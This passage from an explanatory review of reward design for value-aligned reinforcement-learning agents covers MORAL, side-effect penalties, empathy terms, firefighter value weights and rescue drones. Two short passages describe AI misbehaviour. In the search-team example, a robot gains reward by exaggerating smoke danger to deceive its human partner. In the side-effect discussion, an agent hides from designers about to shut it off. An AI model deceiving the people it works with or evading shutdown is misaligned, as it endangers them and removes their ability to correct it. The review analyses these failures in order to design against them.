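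Two identical runs also produce a coin toss. They score exactly one half, the best possible value, but the answer would be worthless because every weighting gives both runs the same total. The rule scores this case the same as real disagreement among the weightings, so a designer who uses it should first discard pairs with nearly the same totals.

In Emergency, 10 queries were enough to produce a policy that saved everyone, and with 25 the agent's behaviour closely matched the preferences that Peschl and colleagues had programmed into a simulated judge. With two weights, the answers had to settle only one ratio, which helps explain why so few were needed.

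The same point applies to *MORAL*'s comparison with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, the 2017 method of Paul Christiano and colleagues, which trains a neural network on comparisons alone. *MORAL* reports comparable results from 25 queries where the older method used 1,000. But the older method had to learn the whole reward from those answers, while MORAL started with a written reward and 50 demonstrations. A designer's choice between the two depends on whether 50 good demonstrations are easier to get than 975 more answers.

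### Vases in the way of a delivery

The second test world, Delivery, is a 16-by-16 grid in which the agent earns the written reward by delivering packages. The agent can also help people and clean the streets, and 8 cells hold vases that break if it walks through them. Peschl and colleagues learned two reward terms here from two demonstrators, one who helps people and one who cleans. Both avoid the vases. The reward thus has three weights, and the simulated judge prefers runs in which the ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning is closest to a target.

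This reward has no separate term for vases. The delivery term doesn't account for them, so any protection comes from the two learned terms, which discourage breaking vases because both demonstrators happened to walk around them. When the preferences put more weight on delivery, the agent broke more vases.

Suppose the three weights add up to 1, with d as the weight on delivery. Suppose also that breaking a vase lowers each learned term by 0.2 but saves enough time to deliver one more package, which adds 0.1 to the delivery term. Breaking the vase then gains the agent 0.1d and loses it 0.2(1 − d), so the agent breaks it whenever d is above two thirds. A judge who wants more deliveries and no broken vases can't express this, because every answer that raises the weight on delivery also lowers the penalty for breaking vases. If the reward had a separate count of broken vases, the weight on that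 count could rise along with d, enough to keep the agent from breaking them.

A learned term can therefore cover a harm that the designer never listed, but the harm shares a single weight with the rest of the demonstrated behaviour, such as helping or cleaning. That may be good enough when the people concerned care a good deal about the helping or cleaning, but it fails when they care about the harm and not much about the rest.

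Peschl and colleagues also tested noisy answers and answers from a hostile judge. Because weights can't be negative, a judge who likes to see vases broken can at worst drive both learned weights to zero, which leaves the agent indifferent to vases. If negative weights were allowed, the agent could come to seek vases out. But the ban on negative weights also keeps an honest judge from correcting a bad habit that the demonstrators share. If both of them trampled flower beds, the judge could only reduce the weights on the learned terms, and would lose help and cleaning in the process.

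Programs supplied every demonstration and answer in these experiments. A simulated judge applies its target ratio consistently and ignores everything outside it. A person who watched the same runs might well object to the vases, but the update could account for that objection only by adjusting its three weights, and might misread it as a strong preference for clean streets.

### The method outside the grid worlds

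Later researchers have mostly kept several learned reward terms but changed how those terms are learned. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested MORAL most directly in *LEMUR*, where they rebuilt it as a baseline for their own method. They ran it on simulated tasks with continuous movement, including a lunar lander, a hopping robot and a running robot. Two simulated teachers with conflicting preferences replaced the single judge, and MORAL learned one reward term from each teacher's demonstrations.

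On the hopping robot, MORAL improved early, peaked midway through training and then steadily got worse. Adikari and colleagues attribute this to the fixed reward terms. The network learned its scores from the states the demonstrators visited, and as the agent improves, it reaches states where those scores are little more than guesses. Emergency couldn't have revealed this problem, because an agent can hardly leave familiar states in a grid of 36 cells. On the running robot, the learned weights also collapsed during training. Adikari and colleagues attribute the collapse to how MORAL tracks the weights, because swapping the algorithm that trains the policy improved training but did not account for the collapse.

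The comparison favours LEMUR in one respect. LEMUR trains six policies with different trade-offs and is scored on the best of the six for each teacher, whereas MORAL has to use a single policy for both. This could explain a gap between the methods, but not why MORAL's scores fell over time.

LEMUR collects comparisons throughout training, uses them to update its reward terms, and then recalculates the reward for everything the agent has already done. This takes far more answers than MORAL's 25. The standard setting is 3,900 queries per teacher, although 260 still gave adequate policies for the running robot. In a small trial with human feedback, two of the paper's authors were the teachers, one favouring speed and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 queries in under half an hour. Both knew the task and the method well, so the trial shows that people can supply the answers,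 but not how well outsiders would do.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues dropped the demonstrations. They ask each person which of two runs better serves a particular value and which one the person prefers overall. They use the first answers to learn one reward term per value, and the second to set the weights for groups of like-minded people. Unlike MORAL's network, this gives every term a name that a person can check. But somebody must list the values beforehand, and omitting a value has the same effect as omitting a feature. They tested the method on simulated societies, including one with a firefighting task.

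A person may also change their mind after training, and MORAL would then have to train again with new weights. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose learning a range of policies in advance and switching between them according to the user's reactions, such as facial expressions. They suggest that these reactions could also hint at objectives missing from the reward. A user who frowns at every policy may be worried about something that none of them accounts for. They report no experiment, and they concede that any correction comes after the misbehaviour.

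### Penalising untypical behaviour

Before MORAL, Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin of National Taiwan University suggested in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) that demonstrations of the task aren't needed. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to achieve. An agent could then learn what is normal from records of people shopping, jogging or wandering about, while the designer writes a reward that covers only the task.

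The method uses these records to estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each state, then adjusts the agent's reward in two cases. If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than people are, the agent receives a penalty. If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to, it receives a bonus for taking it. The penalty and the bonus are both proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the human ones and is zero when they match.

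Suppose an elderly person is standing in the lane to the left of a self-driving car. According to the records, drivers steer left to pick the person up 90% of the time, and go straight or steer right 5% of the time each. The car currently steers left 10% of the time, goes straight 80% and steers right 10%. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 2.1. With thresholds of 10% for "almost never" and 80% for "nearly always", the car's reward rises by 2.1 times a constant when it steers left and falls by 2.1 times another constant when it goes straight. The designer doesn't have to name a feature but still has to set the weights by choosing both constants.

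Wu and Lin tested almost this situation in a simulation called Driving and Rescuing. The car shares the road with slower cars, and elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic. It rescues them by driving through their positions, which takes no time. The written reward deducts 20 for a collision, adds 0.5 for driving straight, and omits rescues. Over 150 runs, the car with added penalties and bonuses rescued significantly more people than the car without them and had about as many collisions. It earned slightly less of the written reward, which Wu and Lin attribute to the lane changes that a rescue requires. They plot the results as curves without totals, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

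The "human" data in this experiment came from a program that moved at random while following ethical rules. Real records would be messier, and the method produces confident estimates from very few records. With Wu and Lin's setting of 95% confidence in the data, each extra record of an action multiplies its odds against every alternative by 19. If a single driver steered left, the estimate for left is 90%. If three drivers steered left and two went straight on, the estimate for left is 95%, so going straight on is treated as something people almost never do, even though two drivers in five did it.

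Where there are no records, the method treats all actions as equally likely, so neither threshold applies and the reward stays as the designer wrote it. A robot in a damaged building would therefore get no warning about a gas line where nobody had been recorded. But it might be penalised for crawling through a duct too narrow for people, since the method can't tell a harmful action from an unusual one. MORAL's learned term has a similar bias towards typical behaviour, but a judge can at least reduce its weight.

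The adjustment also shrinks as the car's behaviour approaches that of the human drivers. When the action probabilities match, the divergence is zero, so there is no bonus or penalty, whereas a feature that counted rescues would still reward each one. The written reward then pushes the car back towards driving straight until the divergence is large enough for the adjustment to stop it. The car is likely to settle between driving straight and matching the humans, and to rescue fewer people than the drivers in the records whenever a rescue loses it much of the written reward.

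Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, replace the human records with a language model. They prompt it to assess the available actions from the standpoints of consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. A formula combines the five assessments into an extra reward for each action. A language model can assess a situation that nobody has recorded, which would help with the gas line. But the formula gives less weight to an assessment that conflicts with the others, so the penalty for a harm may be small if it appears in only one of the five.

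## Breaking a vat to save a person inside

Breaking a vase is always a mistake in MORAL's Delivery world, but *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces grid worlds in which breaking something is sometimes right. The idea comes from an old Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

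An agent crosses a small grid to a goal. It earns 1.00 for arriving and loses 0.01 at every step. The grid contains vats, and in some worlds a person is trapped inside one. The agent can move, wait or smash. A smash permanently breaks every vat in the four neighbouring cells, and it is the only way to free the person. The written reward covers neither vats nor people, so it omits both the harm of breaking a vat and the benefit of freeing someone. An agent that follows it will smash an empty vat to save a few steps, and will leave a person trapped if their vat isn't blocking its path.

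A designer who knew about the vats could add two reward features, vats broken and people freed, and look for a weight for each. Tong and colleagues wanted reward terms that work without this knowledge. In an earlier experiment, from *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, an agent learned to free another by touching a switch, without having to break anything.

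### Two terms from thirty random rewards

Both terms start from 30 reward functions filled with random numbers between 0 and 1. As the agent explores, it learns a Q-function for each of them. Qᵢ(s, a) estimates how much of random reward i the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible, with each step of delay reducing a reward by 1%. Some of the random rewards are high in states where a particular vat is intact. Once the agent breaks that vat, it can no longer collect those high rewards, so the corresponding Q-values fall.

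The side-effect penalty is the average fall, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = average over i of max(0, Qᵢ(s, do nothing) − Qᵢ(s, a))

The empathy term uses the same Q-functions but evaluates them from the other person's position:

empathy = average over i of [Qᵢ(s of the person, a) − Qᵢ(s of the person, do nothing)]

This works because the agent can get stuck too. If it walks into a vat, it stays there until the episode ends, so it learns that the inside of a vat offers very little under most random rewards. The full reward combines the three parts:

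total = (task reward − α × penalty + β × empathy) / ((α + β)/2)

Here is an example with invented Q-values for three random rewards, where the agent stands next to a vat with a person inside.

| Random reward | Agent, if it waits | Agent, if it smashes | Person, if the agent waits | Person, if the agent smashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 8.7 |

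The agent's values fall by 0.2, 0.7 and 0, so the penalty is 0.3. The person's values rise by 3.8, 6.5 and 1.7, so the empathy term is 4.0. With α and β both at 10, the reward for breaking the vat is (−0.01 − 3 + 40)/10, or about 3.7. If the vat is empty, there is no empathy term and the reward is about −0.3.

When α equals β, the formula simplifies to task reward/α − penalty + empathy, so raising both weights together only shrinks the task reward. The ratio of α to β determines whether a rescue justifies the damage. In the example, the rescue does as long as α is less than about 13 times β. Tong and colleagues tried equal weights from 1 to 20 and two unequal pairs, and the agent's behaviour hardly changed in most worlds. With both weights at 1, however, the agent went back to smashing empty vats for a shortcut.

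The empathy term depends on the agent being vulnerable to the same things as the person. A robot that doesn't breathe can walk through smoke without losing any options, so its Q-functions would give it no reason to pull somebody out. The learning rule also never lowers a Q-value. That is harmless in these worlds, where every action has a fixed result, but if results varied by chance, the Q-values would reflect the luckiest outcomes the agent had seen.

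### What each term contributes

Tong and colleagues trained the agent with each combination of terms and recorded what share of the vats stayed intact and what share of the trapped people the agent rescued.

| World | Measure | Task reward only | Task + penalty | Task + empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the shortest path | Vats surviving | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
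| Person in a vat on the path | Vats surviving | 0.013 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| | People rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Person in a vat off the path | Vats surviving | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | People rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| C-shaped world, nobody trapped | Vats surviving | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
| C-shaped world, person trapped | Vats surviving | 0.502 | 0.733 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
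| | People rescued | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Detour world, person trapped | Vats surviving | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |
| | People rescued | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

When nobody is trapped, the empathy term does not apply, and the penalty raises the vats' survival rate from 0.038 to 0.995. When a person is inside the vat on the path, the task reward alone gives a rescue rate of 0.987, but only because the agent smashes the vat to get past it. A designer who tested only this world would wrongly conclude that the task reward is enough to ensure rescues. Adding the penalty stops the smashing, which lowers the rescue rate to 0.003. Adding the empathy term as well raises it to 0.998.

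Counting broken vats isn't enough to judge the agent. In the C-shaped world with a trapped person, about half of the vats survive both under the task reward alone and with all three terms. Under the task reward alone, the agent breaks vats to take a shortcut and rescues almost nobody, but with all three terms it breaks them to get people out.

With the full reward, the agent saves only 0.666 of the vats in the C-shaped world when nobody is trapped. This is hard to reconcile with the path that Tong and colleagues plot for that world, in which the agent walks round without smashing anything. Their learning curves average six training runs, which may have differed. If each run either spared every vat or broke half of them, about a third of the runs spared them all. The penalty may be part of the cause, because it also applies to ordinary steps. Each step away from a cell that some random reward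 favours slightly lowers the Q-value for that reward, and these small penalties add up over a long detour.

In the detour world, the nearest spot from which the agent can free the person is also next to an empty vat, and smashing from there would break both vats. The trained agent takes a longer route and smashes from above, which spares the empty vat. The agent without the penalty does at least as well, with 0.561 of the vats surviving against 0.519 with the penalty, so the penalty doesn't seem to explain the detour. Tong and colleagues suggest that needless breakage also goes against the trapped person's interests. That fits the formula, since a broken vat removes options for anyone who values them, and the empathy term counts the person's losses as well as gains. Testing this would require a world with an empty vat and a free bystander, and none of the six worlds has both.

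So in these experiments the penalty matters only when there is nobody to protect. It would matter more where people are present but the agent can't observe them, as in a damaged building.

### Penalties that need no list of harms

The usual argument for such penalties is that nobody can list every harm. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that a general penalty would let designers state only what the agent should do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues add in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that correcting a reward after each unwelcome surprise is tedious and does nothing about harms nobody has foreseen or observed. They also expect more capable systems to be better at finding gaps in the reward. The vat experiments partly support this argument, because the penalty saved over 99% of the vats on the shortest path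 without any feature for vats.

Tong and colleagues adapted their penalty from attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced. Its simple form is:

penalty = average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking expensive factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, and that the unknown correct goal is probably among them. If the agent stays able to pursue arbitrary goals, designers can still correct the reward later. In their small grid worlds, five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that damage tends to make many goals harder to achieve at once.

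Unlike the version in the vat worlds, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. If the designers were about to switch the agent off, hiding from them would increase what the agent could achieve under almost any reward, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Counting gains discourages hiding, but it also discourages useful changes. The weight on the penalty can also be too high. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and so removes every other option. With a scaled penalty, the goal is therefore worth 1 minus the weight, and the agent never finishes its task if the weight is above 1.

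Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, measures which situations the agent can still bring about. A situation's reachability is γ raised to the number of steps needed to get there, where γ is 1 or slightly less. If the agent can no longer get there, the reachability is zero.

penalty = average over situations x of max(0, reach of x after doing nothing − reach of x after acting)

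They designed it to replace a cruder penalty that checks only whether the agent can return to a baseline state. The cruder penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In the vat worlds, it would let an agent that had freed a person smash every other vat without further penalty.

A measure of reach also has to treat getting to a state and getting back from it separately. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that if a planner's distance measure is the same in both directions, the added penalty for an irreversible outcome is at most three times the length of the plan, however long the episode lasts. The planner may then risk permanent damage to avoid a longer, safe route.

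The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues turns the penalty into a bonus for being able to do other tasks afterwards:

bonus = average over possible goals i of γ^(steps needed to reach goal i)

In one test world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest solution is to push it permanently into a corner. An agent with a bonus for reversibility did this in every episode because any push was irreversible, while the agent with the future-task bonus never did. But larger worlds require a neural network to estimate the future-task bonus, and with that estimate the agent caused the side effect in about 22% of episodes.

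This bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish away from the diner so that tasks involving the dish would stay possible. The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and to use the larger of the two agents' step counts in the formula. A goal that would have become impossible anyway then adds nothing to the bonus. In a deterministic environment, this version gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

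The choice of baseline affects rescues. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that rescues a vase from disposal, collects the reward and then throws the vase away, because the vase would have been destroyed without the robot. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive but can miss delayed harm. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no incentive to go back.

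The broadest test so far, a 2020 study by Turner and colleagues, used SafeLife, a large grid game with billions of possible states, in which living patterns change over time and an agent can disrupt them just by coming close. A single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced from random exploration, cut side effects to between 28% and about 75% of their former level across four tasks. The agent performed at least as well as before on three of them. This is good evidence that the idea works beyond tiny grids, though the agent stopped moving when the penalty was much stronger.

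### Why a rescue earns nothing

None of these methods gives the agent a reason to free a trapped person. Suppose vat A holds a person and vat B is empty. Each vat can be intact or broken, so there are four configurations, all of which the agent can reach at the start. Smashing either vat leaves two within reach, so relative reachability (with γ = 1) gives the same penalty of 0.5 for smashing A to free the person as for smashing B needlessly.

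Freeing the person doesn't count as a gain, because the agent could already reach that situation by smashing vat A later. If the list of situations also included all the places the freed person might go, smashing vat A would remove a smaller share of the situations and the penalty would be lower. But the penalty can't fall below zero, which is the penalty for doing nothing, so the agent would still walk past.

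The vat ablation is almost a direct test of attainable utility preservation, since its penalty differs from that method's mainly in ignoring gains. With only the task reward and the penalty, the agent rescued at most 0.3% of the trapped people in any world.

A penalty that counts gains discourages a rescue more when the rescue is urgent. If the person will drown on the next step, doing nothing destroys every option that involves a living person, while breaking the vat preserves those options. Attainable utility preservation treats this difference as a large change, so the penalty for saving a drowning person can exceed the penalty for breaking an empty vat. The future-task bonus without a baseline might favour the rescue, for the same reason that it favours taking the sushi. Adding the baseline removes both incentives. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues defines interference as departing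 from the default for any purpose other than the current task, and an unrewarded rescue fits that definition.

They accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but don't count these as side effects because the agent didn't cause them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly points out that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performed, so a robot that stands by while someone drowns counts as having had no impact.

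The incentive to rescue the person therefore has to come from the task reward, as it does for making the omelette. Suppose a rescue adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and smashing the empty vat saves 4 steps. With a penalty of 0.5 per smash, the penalty's weight must be above 8 to protect the empty vat and below 20 to permit the rescue. The weight on the gas line has a lower and an upper limit too. But the designer only has to list the benefits the agent should bring about, and that list may be much shorter than a list of the harms it should avoid. Krakovna and colleagues also suggested in 2018 giving some situations more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help to distinguish people from vats, although it would bring back some of the work that a general penalty is meant to save.

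Recent versions keep the comparison with doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-functions with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller models. It adjusts the penalty's weight during use until bad outcomes occur no more often than a chosen rate. The penalty still counts changes in both directions, so freeing somebody adds to the penalty if it raises a score.

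Other researchers apply the idea to language-model agents that call software tools, for example to delete a file or send a payment. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for declaring how far each tool call can be undone, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. *POLAR* (2026) scores each call by whether another call can reverse or compensate for it, gives irreversible calls a zero, and blocks calls that score too low. Such a block is easier to check than a weighted penalty, but it would also stop the agent from breaking the vat to save a person inside.

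### Counting other people's prospects

The empathy term succeeds where the penalties fail because it looks at somebody else's options. The agent loses a little when it breaks the vat, and the trapped person gains nearly everything. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had already built a reward on this idea, using estimates of what other people want instead of random rewards. When the agent finishes, it receives

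total = α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected future reward of the others

α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. In a version where the agents act at the same time, two agents each need to build a box in a workshop with one key. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. If it returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers its own score by 8 and raises the second's by 8.

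This reward can distinguish breaking a vat to save someone from breaking one needlessly. Suppose a vat's owner would lose 1 if it broke, and a person trapped inside would gain 4. If the reward weights both people equally, breaking the occupied vat is worth 3 and breaking an empty one is worth −1. The damage already counts because the owner minds it, so no separate penalty is necessary.

Alamdari and colleagues also tried a more cautious version that only discourages making others worse off, by capping each person's future reward at its level when the agent started. A trapped person starts at a low level, so the agent gets no reward for freeing them and has no more reason to break the vat than under relative reachability. A designer who wants rescues has to reward the agent for improving people's lives, and accept some meddling as a result. In another of their examples, an agent that gives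 a gardener's reward ten times the weight of its own builds a fence around the garden, even though this reduces its own reward by 50 and forces a third agent to take a longer route.

The hard part is finding out what the others want. Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent has a probability distribution over other people's value functions. They suggest obtaining it by watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but they don't develop any of these methods. They also warn that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. Tong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming everyone benefits from having more options. That is a reasonable guess about a person stuck in a vat, but an agent that relied on it would also break the vat of someone hiding inside by choice.

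## Firefighting and search missions with two reward terms

A fire service could learn what makes a good rescue from its own firefighters, although they may disagree about how much risk a rescue justifies. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this kind of disagreement in a simulated high-rise fire. Their reward has two terms, each named after a value. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible, even in dangerous conditions. They assume that people agree on what the two values mean and differ only in how they weight them, so the method learns the two terms once for everybody and then a pair of weights for each person.

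### Two values in a burning building

Six features describe the situation: the fire's intensity, the number of occupants, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the building, the firefighter's health, and the floor. Together they allow 1,200 states. The firefighter has seven actions, so a full table of rewards would need 8,400 entries for each value.

The simulator computes the true scores from a short list of rules. The table shows these scores for a fire at the highest intensity, with people inside, no equipment ready and poor knowledge of the building. The last three columns give the reward for the next action alone, with the weight on professionalism listed first.

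| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Weights 0.2, 0.8 | Weights 0.6, 0.4 | Weights 0.8, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Attack the fire | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Study the building | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

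A firefighter who mostly values proximity starts the evacuation at once. One with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 contains the fire, and one who mostly values professionalism studies the building first.

The learner doesn't see these rules. To learn a term, it receives pairs of trajectories and, for each pair, a number y that measures how much better the first one serves the value:

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

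Here A(τ) is the true total for that value over trajectory τ. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but y is now a measurement rather than the probability of an answer. If one run totals 4 on professionalism and the other 3, y is 0.73, from which the learner can recover the difference of 1. A single answer to an ordinary preference query would show only which run was better. The method uses the size of the difference because it later adds the two terms, and a weight of 0.6 on professionalism has a clear meaning only if both terms keep their scale.

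A neural network for each value then learns to score actions so that the y it produces matches the given one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 pairs drawn from 9,000 trajectories of 50 steps each. They tested the learned terms on 1,000 random pairs under six different weightings. In more than 98% of cases, the learned terms matched the true ones on which trajectory was better or whether the two were about equal.

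The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one firefighter's weights. It adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy takes each action in each state as often as the firefighter does. For six simulated firefighters, it recovered every weight to within 0.002. For example, it estimated weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601.

The average gap in visits ended below 0.005, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a run of 50 steps averages only 0.006 visits to each of the 8,400 combinations of state and action. The recovered weights are more convincing. Still, the test was easier than a real case would be, because the learner used each firefighter's complete policy for comparison, whereas a fire service would have only a limited number of recorded missions.

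### Most of the work is in the terms

As in MORAL, the two weights are much easier to learn than the terms. Each of the two networks has more than 11,000 adjustable numbers. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 pairs would need 83 hours to rate them, and the ratings would be much rougher than the simulator's exact differences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate each run on a fixed scale and a program could compute y from those ratings. They also prove that if a term is linear in p features, exact comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen runs are enough to learn it. A designer who finds good features for professionalism could therefore avoid most of the 83 hours of rating.

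In this simulation, the choice of weights also makes only a moderate difference. A firefighter who cares only about proximity still averages 4.3 on professionalism, compared with 4.9 for one who cares only about professionalism.

A mistake in a term is harder to correct. According to the paper's description, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. But the rule for professionalism subtracts 0.1 from the score for evacuation when knowledge is good, and nothing when it is poor. This small discrepancy is probably a slip, but the learner would still learn it, and no pair of weights would remove it. Also, neither term penalises an injury to the firefighter until the firefighter is incapacitated, at which point both drop to −1.

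Even the weights are hard to learn when the reward terms rise and fall together. In a second test, on a map of part of Shanghai, simulated drivers chose routes by fuel use, comfort and travel time. Fast roads also tend to save fuel. One driver gave no weight to fuel, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to time, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimated weights produced the same routes, so the error did no harm on this map, but it could lead to the wrong routes on a map where the fastest road burns the most fuel.

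### Health against time in a search team

A team of people and robots that searches damaged buildings could use two costs as its terms:

R = −w_h × (health lost) − w_t × (minutes spent)

Suppose a robot scouts a building and tells a human searcher how likely it is to contain smoke. Putting on breathing apparatus takes 2 minutes, and walking into smoke without it reduces the searcher's health by 10 points. The apparatus is worth the delay when 10 × w_h × (chance of smoke) is greater than 2 × w_t.

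The robot gives both reward terms a weight of 1, while the searcher is in a hurry and has a time weight, w_t, of 3. The robot estimates a 40% chance of smoke. Under the robot's weights, the expected reward is −2 with the apparatus and −4 without it, so the searcher should wear it. Under the searcher's weights, the expected reward is −6 with the apparatus and −4 without it. If the robot reports 40%, the searcher goes in unprotected and the robot's expected reward is −4. If it reports 90% and the searcher believes it, the searcher wears the apparatus and the robot's reward is −2.

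So a robot with this reward does best by exaggerating the danger, at least until the searcher stops believing it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, cite their earlier finding that a robot can gain task reward by deceiving its human partner. They also cite Chen and colleagues, whose experiment with human participants showed that optimising only for the task can reduce people's trust in the robot.

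Giving the robot the searcher's weights would remove the motive to exaggerate, because both would then prefer to go in without the apparatus. That seems right when only the searcher is at risk. But if the health term also covers the people trapped inside, one searcher's impatience is a poor basis for its weight.

Guo and colleagues keep the robot's task reward and add a term for trust. They represent a person's trust with two running totals, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones, so that average trust is α/(α + β). If both start at 5, and a success adds 1 to α while a failure adds 2 to β, one success raises trust from 50% to 55% and one failure lowers it to 42%. Experiments with people have also found that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it.

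A bonus for high trust in every round could tempt the robot to neglect the search. The added term therefore pays only for changes:

trust reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential Φ is a number that depends on trust, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a mission of N rounds, this reward adds up to γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state), because the values in between cancel. Guo and colleagues prove that the robot never gives up more task reward than the discounted increase in the expected final Φ. Trust lies between 0 and 1, so if γ is 1 and Φ is 5 times average trust, the robot gives up at most 5 points of task reward for trust over the whole mission, however long it lasts.

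This makes the weight on trust easier to choose than most, since the designer only has to decide how much task performance to give up for it. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, the term increased trust with little loss in task performance. But only trust at the end of the mission counts, because the values in between cancel, so the robot could still mislead the searcher early on and win the trust back later.

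### What rescue drones earn reward for

The drone in Guo and Lai (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient UAV-ISAC*, visits six places after a disaster. At three of them it has to locate a survivor from radio echoes, and at the other three it has to send information to a rescue team. Its reward at each step is

r = 2 × progress + 150 × visits + 20 × energy efficiency + 50 × speed − w × (weak signal + poor sensing) + final settlement

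The speed term reaches its maximum of 1 when the drone flies at the speed that uses the least energy per metre. The penalty weight w rises from 0.5 to 5 during training. The drone receives a final reward of 500 for a completed mission, plus 300 times the average energy efficiency. It loses 300 if it leaves the area, and otherwise 80 for every place it has not served.

In *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions*, Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez (2024) designed a drone that brings food to a survivor. Its reward has four terms, whose weights depend on whether the drone is near the survivor, near an obstacle, near both or near neither. They chose the weights with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns comparisons between pairs of objectives into weights. The comparisons were based partly on a survey of 150 people, who said they would be more likely to run from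 a drone if it approached faster.

| Drone | Term | Weight | Does it penalise harm to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Lai | Places not served | 80 each | Yes, if a survivor is not located or a team not informed |
| Guo and Lai | Weak signal, poor sensing | 0.5 to 5 | Indirectly, through the quality of the service |
| Guo and Lai | Visits, completed mission | 150, 500 | No, but they reward help |
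| Guo and Lai | Progress, speed, energy efficiency | 2, 50, 20 (300 at the end) | No, efficiency only |
| Guo and Lai | Leaving the area | 300 | No |
| Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez | Human preference | 0.035 to 0.631 | Yes, if the drone flies too close or frightens the survivor |
| Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez | Obstacle avoidance | 0.042 to 0.724 | Indirectly, by preventing crashes |
| Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez | Time | 0.083 to 0.417 | Indirectly, since the survivor is waiting |
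| Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez | Energy | 0.083 to 0.417 | No, efficiency only |

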